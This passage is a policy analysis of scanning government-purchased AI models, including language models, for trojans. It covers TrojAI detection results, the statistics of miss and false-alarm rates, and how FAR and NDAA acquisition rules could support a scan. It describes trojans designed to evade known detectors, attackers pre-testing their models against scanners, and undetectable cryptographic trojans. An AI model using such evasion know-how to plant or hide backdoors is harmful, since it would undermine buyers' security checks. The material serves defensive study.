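Mazeika and colleagues tested this in their competition. One task was to plant trojans that worked on more than 97% of triggered inputs but couldn't be found by three known detectors. The best of those detectors had an AUC of 0.94 against ordinary trojans, but only 0.49 against the winning entry, which is no better than chance.

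The organizers then used one of the top three methods to train 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them trojaned, and invited teams to detect the trojans. Two teams ranked every trojaned network above every clean one, while Neural Cleanse and two other existing detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60. A buyer therefore has good reason to keep the scanner secret or change it often. But the networks were small, and the teams were competing to catch one particular attack, whereas a buyer wouldn't know which attack to prepare for.

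The attacker can also settle for a trojan that works less often. In the April 2024 round on large language models, the testers accepted only trojans that worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs, and four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC. Reese and colleagues describe a later test of those four detectors on 12 leftover models with less reliable trojans. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as random guessing.

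Less reliable trojans weren't always so hard to find. In the 2023 question-answering round, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, even though most of the leftover trojans fell far short of the round's standard for success. A weak trojan can still be enough for an attacker who gets many tries, because a trigger that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

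### How many test models are enough?

According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, half of the models in the April 2024 round had trojans, so about six of the 12 sealed test models did. A detector that caught all six could still have a high miss rate and have been lucky. If a detector misses a share $p$ of trojaned models, its chance of catching all $n$ in a test is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

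$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For six models, $p$ is 39%. The table gives the same limit for larger tests, on the assumption that the detector misses nothing.

| Test | Trojaned models | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models, April 2024 | about 6 | 39% |
| Object detection, Round 10 | 72 | 4% |
| Sentiment classification, Round 5 | 252 | 1.2% |
| 2022 academic competition | 500 | 0.6% |

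Most detectors miss some trojaned models. One that missed 7 of 72 would have a measured miss rate of about 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

The same arithmetic causes more trouble for false alarms. If trojans are rare, the buyer needs a false alarm rate of around 0.1%, and establishing that would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The largest TrojAI test set for detection had 252 clean models. A buyer could train thousands more small malware classifiers, but could hardly do the same with large language models.

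These margins account only for chance in which models were drawn for the test. They apply only if the models a buyer receives are like the ones in the test, and a detector that has overfitted to one round's models may do much worse on a supplier's.

### Two scans in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to screen every model with weight analysis and then search for a trigger only in the ones it flags. Suppose that each of the two scans catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 10% of clean ones, and that their errors are independent. Here are the results for 100,000 models, 100 of them trojaned.

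| Rule | Trojaned models rejected | Clean models rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Reject if both scans flag the model | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |
| Reject if either scan flags the model | 99 | 18,981 | 0.5% |

Requiring two flags removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses nine more trojans. It also saves computing time. The existing image scanners needed 50 hours per model in Round 10, or 5,000 hours for 100 models. If the weight scan passes about 90 of them, the slow search runs only on the other 10 or so, which takes about 500 hours.

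The gain depends on the two tests making errors independently. If the trigger search also wrongly flags half of the clean models that the weight scan wrongly flags, the buyer rejects 4,995 clean models instead of 999, and only 1.6% of rejections are correct.

The final report has no test of weight analysis followed by trigger inversion, but it has two studies of detector ensembles, which combine several detectors' scores into one. Its argument for ensembles starts from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. For example, if three detectors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time.

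One study combined detectors in Rounds 1 to 9, using two standard methods trained on the detectors' scores on the test models. An ensemble beat every individual detector on those same models in all nine rounds, but did so in only five rounds on the holdout models, which weren't used to train the ensembles. In Rounds 2 and 8, one of the ensembles had a worse cross-entropy than a detector that always outputs 0.5.

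Reese and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was that the detectors made similar errors. They cite the correlations between the detectors' scores, which averaged between 0.68 and 0.87 depending on the round and set of models. But accurate detectors tend to produce similar scores because they are usually right. On a half-trojaned test set, two detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes have a correlation of 0.64. If they are right 95% of the time, it is 0.81. We therefore can't tell from the reported correlations whether the detectors made the same mistakes.

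The other study is better evidence that the mistakes differ, at least between teams. It used random forests to combine detectors from Rounds 3 and 6 and scored them by cross-entropy on the holdout models:

| Detectors combined | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| The best single team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |

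The selection included five of the 17 detectors in Round 3 and four of the seven in Round 6. If every team's detectors had made the same mistakes, adding another team's would hardly have helped. In Round 6, the forest also beat the best individual detector, which scored 0.296, while both ensembles from the other study did worse than that detector, so how the scores are combined evidently matters a great deal. A buyer would also need labeled models to train the forest, which used 288 in Round 3 and 480 in Round 6.

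A small decision tree for Round 3 comes closest to a two-stage screen. It starts with a detector that scores every model either 0.1 or 0.9, then applies another team's detector, which can override a high score. Of the 136 models that got low scores from both detectors, 130 were clean. But the researchers built the tree from those same models and found that such trees could do much worse on new ones.

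Other figures in the final report suggest that different detectors raise false alarms on the same clean models. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models drew false alarms from at least half of the teams. Chance alone could produce some of this overlap, but in Round 5, half of the 36 such models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use, and many also had unusually strong adversarial training. A second scan is least likely to clear clean models like these, which are also the most likely to be wrongly flagged by the first.

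Weight analysis and trigger inversion use different evidence, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of two trigger searches. Until someone measures the overlap on the same models, the 7.5% in the table is better read as a hopeful figure than as an estimate.

### The cost of each mistake

A buyer who rejects a sound model loses time, has to find a replacement and may face a dispute with an honest supplier. Reese and colleagues note that throwing away a complex and expensive model is often impractical. Accepting a trojaned model could do far more harm. Their examples include an intrusion detector that lets an attacker through and a power system that fails on command.

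If the buyer can put rough prices on both mistakes, it is cheaper on average to reject a model whenever its chance of having a trojan, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a sound model}}{\text{cost of rejecting a sound model} + \text{cost of accepting a trojaned one}}$$

Suppose that rejecting a sound model costs $1 million, accepting one with a trojan costs $100 million, and the buyer can replace a rejected model with a safe one. The buyer should then reject a model only if its chance of containing a trojan is above 1/101, or about 1%. With a base rate of one in 1,000 and the 90% detector, a flagged model has a 0.9% chance of containing a trojan, so the buyer should accept it. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, rejecting every flagged model would prevent $900 million in damage but cost $999 million, because 999 of the rejected models would be sound.

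If half of the models have trojans, the buyer should reject even those that pass, because each still has a 10% chance of containing one. With these costs, the scan affects the decision only if the base rate is between about one in 900 and one in 12. The buyer should accept every model if the base rate is lower than that and reject every model if it is higher. A better detector widens this range, and a larger potential loss shifts it down. If a trojan could cost $10 billion, for example, the buyer should reject even models that pass this detector when the base rate is only one in 1,000.

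### For and against a hard gate

Under a hard gate, every flagged model fails, and nobody can override the flag. The main advantage is that an official eager to take delivery can't explain the flag away. A hard gate also forces attackers to do more work, because anyone who plants a trojan with a published recipe and doesn't check it against detectors would run a serious risk of getting caught. The prospect of a scan might also deter a supplier from trying. The case for a hard gate is strongest for types of small model that the agency buys often, such as classifiers for malicious PDF files, because the agency can afford to build hundreds of labeled examples and measure the error rates itself.

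The main argument against a pass/fail rule is that most of the suppliers it penalized would be honest if trojans are as rare as the repository scans suggest. The rule might also discourage adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool. In several TrojAI rounds, the clean models that many detectors flagged tended to have had more adversarial training, so a supplier who wanted to pass the scan might do less of it.

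Capable attackers could test their models against the scan in advance or use one of the trojans that cryptographers have proved no efficient scan can find. Reese and colleagues recommend rigorous testing before a model goes into a critical system, but they consider no single safeguard sufficient. They also recommend checking where the data and model came from, filtering inputs, and monitoring the model in use.

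Much of the base-rate problem comes from rejecting a model because of a probability alone. With a reconstructed trigger, a buyer could instead reject any traffic-sign classifier that a patch below a certain size can reliably fool, whether or not anyone planted the weakness. This rule doesn't depend on how common trojans are, but its results depend on the size limit. In experiments on Round 11, patches 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image consistently fooled clean classifiers, while 16-pixel patches typically worked on fewer than 20% of images.

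## What do US government buying rules require, and could they include a trojan scan?

Neither the general inspection rules for federal contracts nor the AI-security provisions of the latest defense authorization act require a trojan scan, but both allow one. An agency that takes delivery of a model's weights can write a scan into the contract and reject the model if it fails, but one that only rents access has much less to inspect.

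### Poisoning and tampering in the defense act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is an annual law that sets policy for the Defense Department. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and its Section 1513 comes closest to addressing trojans. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". The section doesn't mention trojans, backdoors or scans. However, Crowell & Moring's legal commentary *CMMC for AI?* defines data poisoning to include contaminating training data to embed hidden vulnerabilities, a description that fits many trojans.

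The Secretary must then amend the department's purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework. This could make a scan a standard condition of defense contracts. But the duties fall on the companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, so the framework might cover only how they guard their data and weights, without requiring a test of the delivered model. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment, which would count against a scan that rejected many sound models.

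The section defines AI technology to include model weights and "software used for evaluating the trustworthiness" of a system. This seems to cover a trojan scanner, which an agency has good reason to keep secret.

A scan could fit under two other sections, though neither mentions one. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address "model tampering" and "supply chain attacks" and set standards for testing systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (AGORA, 2025) requires a common framework by 1 June 2027 for assessing AI models, including testing procedures. The department must then use it to assess every major AI system by the start of 2028.

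The department had to give Congress an update on Section 1513 by mid-June 2026 and a review of its AI security practices by 31 August. The act doesn't require it to publish either, so outsiders may not learn what it decided. For the fiscal 2027 act, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which might collect reports of trojans that users discover.

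### Screening the maker instead of the model

Several existing and proposed rules exclude AI based on who made it. Section 1532 of the 2026 act bars AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A proposed revision of the government-wide purchasing rules would create a single "do not buy" list of companies that pose security risks, according to FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process*.

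In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed banning AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. It dropped the ban in June after industry criticism, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

A rule about origin is easy to apply and can keep out a hostile supplier, but it doesn't help when an American company has unknowingly trained its model on a few hundred poisoned web pages.

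### Other rules for buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets AI policy for civilian agencies. Its purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy effective, trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. A companion memorandum on the use of AI requires agencies to stop or pause any high-impact system that doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. That rule applies to systems already in use, so it comes too late to determine whether an agency accepts a system. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is nonbinding guidance that gives agencies shared definitions of poisoning and backdoors.

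Intelligence agencies, the customers TrojAI was meant for, have their own rules. According to the national-security publication Lawfare, the 2026 act directs them to track their AI systems (Section 6602) and set testing standards based on risk (Section 6603). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that a 2024 government framework for managing AI risks in national security was still in force in December 2025.

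The most detailed new contract language concerns political neutrality. On 20 October 2026 the Defense Department issued contract templates for carrying out an OMB memorandum on "unbiased AI". MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), OMB asks agencies in the memorandum to make compliance a material requirement so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem.

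A trojan clause could follow the same procedure. If the scanner flagged a model, the agency would notify the supplier in writing and give it a fixed time to explain how it trained the model and to help with further tests. The agency could end the contract if the supplier refused. This would be gentler on honest suppliers than rejecting every flagged model outright.

### How acceptance works

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The government began rewriting it in 2025, and nearly all agencies have adopted the interim versions while formal rulemaking continues, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*. Part 46 covers inspection and acceptance. Schwabe's *Part 46* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, describes acceptance as the act by which the government takes ownership of goods or approves services.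 Agencies must check quality before acceptance and, with some exceptions, reject whatever doesn't meet the contract.

For ordinary fixed-price purchases of goods, a standard clause, FAR's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), lets the government test all supplies before acceptance, "to the extent practicable", as long as the tests don't unduly delay the work. The clause was still in the regulation in March 2026. The government can reject supplies that are "defective in material or workmanship" or that otherwise don't conform to the contract. A supplier who offers a rejected item again has to disclose the earlier rejection, which would make it harder to change a few weights in a rejected model and quietly resubmit it.

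Part 46 also allows tests that only the government performs, such as those that need equipment suppliers and commercial laboratories don't ordinarily have. One of its examples is ballistic testing of ammunition. A trojan scan runs on ordinary computers, but the agency's collection of clean and trojaned models could count as the special equipment. Reserving the scan for the government would also keep suppliers from getting the scanner.

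For commercial products, the long-standing text of Part 46 requires agencies to rely on the supplier's own quality checks, instead of government testing, until the supplier offers the product for acceptance. An agency could still scan the model on delivery.

### A trojan discovered after delivery

Under the FAR clause, acceptance is conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or anything else the contract provides. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but a reasonable inspection would have missed. Many trojans seem to qualify, since attackers design them to pass ordinary tests.

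Whether a trojan counts as a latent defect may depend on whether the agency scanned the model and what the scan found. Suppose an agency accepts a traffic-sign classifier and finds a trojan in it a year later. If the model passed a scan on delivery, the agency has good evidence that the defect was latent. If the agency never scanned the model, the supplier could argue that a reasonable inspection would have included a scan, and this argument will get stronger as scans become more common. If a scan flagged the model and the agency accepted it anyway, the supplier could say that the agency had been warned. An agency that scans should therefore keep the results and record why it accepted any flagged model.

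The agency also has to show that the trojan was in the model on the day of acceptance, because its staff may have fine-tuned the model since then or an intruder may have altered it. The simplest precaution is to keep an untouched copy of the delivered file with its hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash.

A claim for a latent defect doesn't depend on who planted the trojan. Fraud is harder to prove, because someone at the supplier must have known about the trojan or lied about something else that mattered. If the trojan came from poisoned web pages, the supplier may not have known about it. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists misrepresenting the origin or quality of training data among the risks under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies for defrauding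 the government. A supplier that lied about screening its data for poison might be liable even if it didn't know about the trojan.

If the agency proves a latent defect, it can require the supplier to correct or replace the model at no extra charge, or to repay a fair part of the price. Correction is the weakest of these remedies because nobody can confirm that a repaired model is clean. A replacement is better only if the supplier doesn't train it on the same poisoned data.

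### What evidence would a rejection need?

Before acceptance, the agency needs to show only that the model doesn't conform to the contract, so the evidence it needs depends on the contract's wording.

The contract could require the model to score below a cutoff on the agency's trojan scan. The agency could then reject the model on its score alone, and the supplier would bear the risk of a false alarm. Honest suppliers would presumably charge more or decline to bid, especially if they couldn't run the scanner on their own models first.

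The contract could instead prohibit hidden behavior that somebody planted. This is closer to what the agency cares about, but a violation is harder to prove because the supplier can blame even a working trigger on an accident of training. Reese and colleagues found such an accident in a clean image classifier, whose performance on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They warn that an attacker might be able to use such a natural weakness as a trigger.

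The contract could instead require that no small patch reliably fools the model, whether or not someone planted the weakness. The agency could then prove a breach by repeating the test in front of the supplier.

Contracting officers and judges would also have to understand the evidence, and reconstructed image triggers are often hard to recognize. TrojAI researchers entered a method called FEUD in a 2024 competition on this problem. FEUD reconstructs a trigger, has an AI model describe it, and then has an image generator redraw it using that description. The organizers showed the pictures to 100 people and asked them to choose the right trigger from eight options. 92% chose correctly for a clownfish patch, but only 5% did for an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing.

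FEUD had the second-highest average score in the competition, but when the generator redraws a picture, it adds details that were not in the original reconstruction. In a dispute, the agency would therefore do better to rely on that reconstruction and its measured effect on the model, and use the redrawn picture only to explain them.

### What the contract has to provide

A general right to test the model doesn't give the agency everything that a scan needs.

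| What the scan needs | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| The weights | Delivery of the weights and the code to run them, including an uncompressed version if there is one |
| A reference model | The name and exact version of any public model the supplier started from |
| Clean sample inputs | Examples for every class or task, or permission for the agency to collect its own |
| Labeled clean and trojaned models | The architecture and training details well before delivery, so that the agency can build the collection |
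| Computing time | A test period long enough for the slowest scan |
| A scan of every update | Advance notice of changes, and the right to keep the old version until the new one passes |

An agency without a labeled collection may be able to use a method that Reese and colleagues describe. It trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compares them with it using a statistical test on L1 norms (sums of absolute values). If the suspect model has a trojan, discrepancies appear between it and the students. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful methods when little data is available. But some AI suppliers' standard terms forbid customers to train other models on output from the supplier's model, so the contract might need an exception.

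Scanning would be a continuing expense, because an update may change weights throughout the model and so require a new scan. Contracting officers already ask whether retraining or a version change after the award is routine maintenance or a change to the contract, according to the National Law Review's article on defense contracting. An agency that receives monthly updates and scans each one with a 10% false alarm rate would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors were independent. Successive versions of a model are usually similar, so the scanner would probably repeat its earlier result more often than it would with independent errors.

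On 28 September 2026, GSA issued a contract clause for purchases of language-model systems, effective 19 October. The clause requires contractors to give notice of model changes and security incidents, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. An agency could scan again whenever it receives notice of a model change.

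### Delivered models and hosted services

The inspection clause covers "all supplies called for by the contract". If the contract calls only for access to a model on the supplier's servers, the agency doesn't receive the weights and can't scan them. Much of the Defense Department's access to advanced AI is probably of this kind. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose leading models are closed. (The department has since designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is challenging the designation in court, as The Vanguard USA reports.)

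An agency using a hosted model could require the supplier to provide the token probabilities that a detector such as BAIT needs. It could also have the supplier or an independent laboratory scan the weights and report the result, but it would then need some assurance that the scanned model is the one it is using and that the supplier won't later replace it.

An agency can scan an open-weight model as often as it likes. But if its staff download the model from a public repository, there may be no supplier who has to replace it or refund the price. If a contractor delivers a product built on the model, the agency can hold the contractor to the contract. GSA's language-model clause can likewise hold contractors to its own requirements even when they don't control the underlying model. Contractors who build on public models therefore have a good reason to scan them before delivery.

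### Signatures and bills of materials

Provenance checks trace where a model came from, and a digital signature is the simplest kind. The developer computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered or swapped the file since the developer signed it, whether in storage or on its way to the buyer, and it does not have the uncertainty of a trojan scan. It cannot detect a trojan planted during training, because the developer would have signed a model that already contained the trojan.

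A failed signature check could also be useful evidence that a model is counterfeit. Under Part 46, counterfeits include an unauthorized alteration that someone has knowingly misrepresented as an authentic, unmodified item from the original manufacturer. A trojaned copy of a well-known model might meet that definition. An agency needs only credible evidence that raises reasonable doubt about an item's authenticity to treat it as a suspected counterfeit.

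A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the public model it started from, its training datasets and the software used. From this list, the agency would learn which reference model to use in a weight scan. If researchers later found a trojan in a public model, the agency could look up which of its purchases were based on that model. The list is only as reliable as the supplier's records, and naming a dataset doesn't show that it hasn't been poisoned. Open-source tools for signing models already exist. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can also describe AI models and their data.

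### What became of TrojAI's tools

Reese and colleagues discuss the program's commercial and government impact in their final chapter, but name no agency or company that uses its detectors. An intelligence agency could be using them without saying so. The public datasets have helped researchers around the world develop new methods, although the program engaged fewer outside researchers than its organizers had hoped. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seems to be ending too soon, but that other programs at IARPA and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, are looking to continue the work.

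An agency that adopted the detectors would have to keep developing them. Adapting a detector to a new kind of model took the teams significant work, and many detectors were extremely sensitive to settings such as learning rates. TrojAI also didn't test detectors on audio and speech models, advanced reasoning models, or AI agents (which carry out tasks by themselves), all of which an agency might buy today.

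Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up either a red team, whose members attack a system to find its weaknesses, or a certification body to test models before they enter critical systems. For trojan scans, a shared certification body has clear advantages over separate teams in every agency, because it could build one labeled collection of models for each common architecture and investigate enough flagged models to learn how often the flags are right. Section 1533 already directs the Defense Department to develop procedures for using other agencies' assessments. The main risk is that an attacker who stole the shared scanner could prepare trojaned models for every agency at once.

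Input filtering and monitoring, two of the other safeguards they recommend, can work without access to the weights, so an agency could require them in contracts for hosted models it cannot scan.
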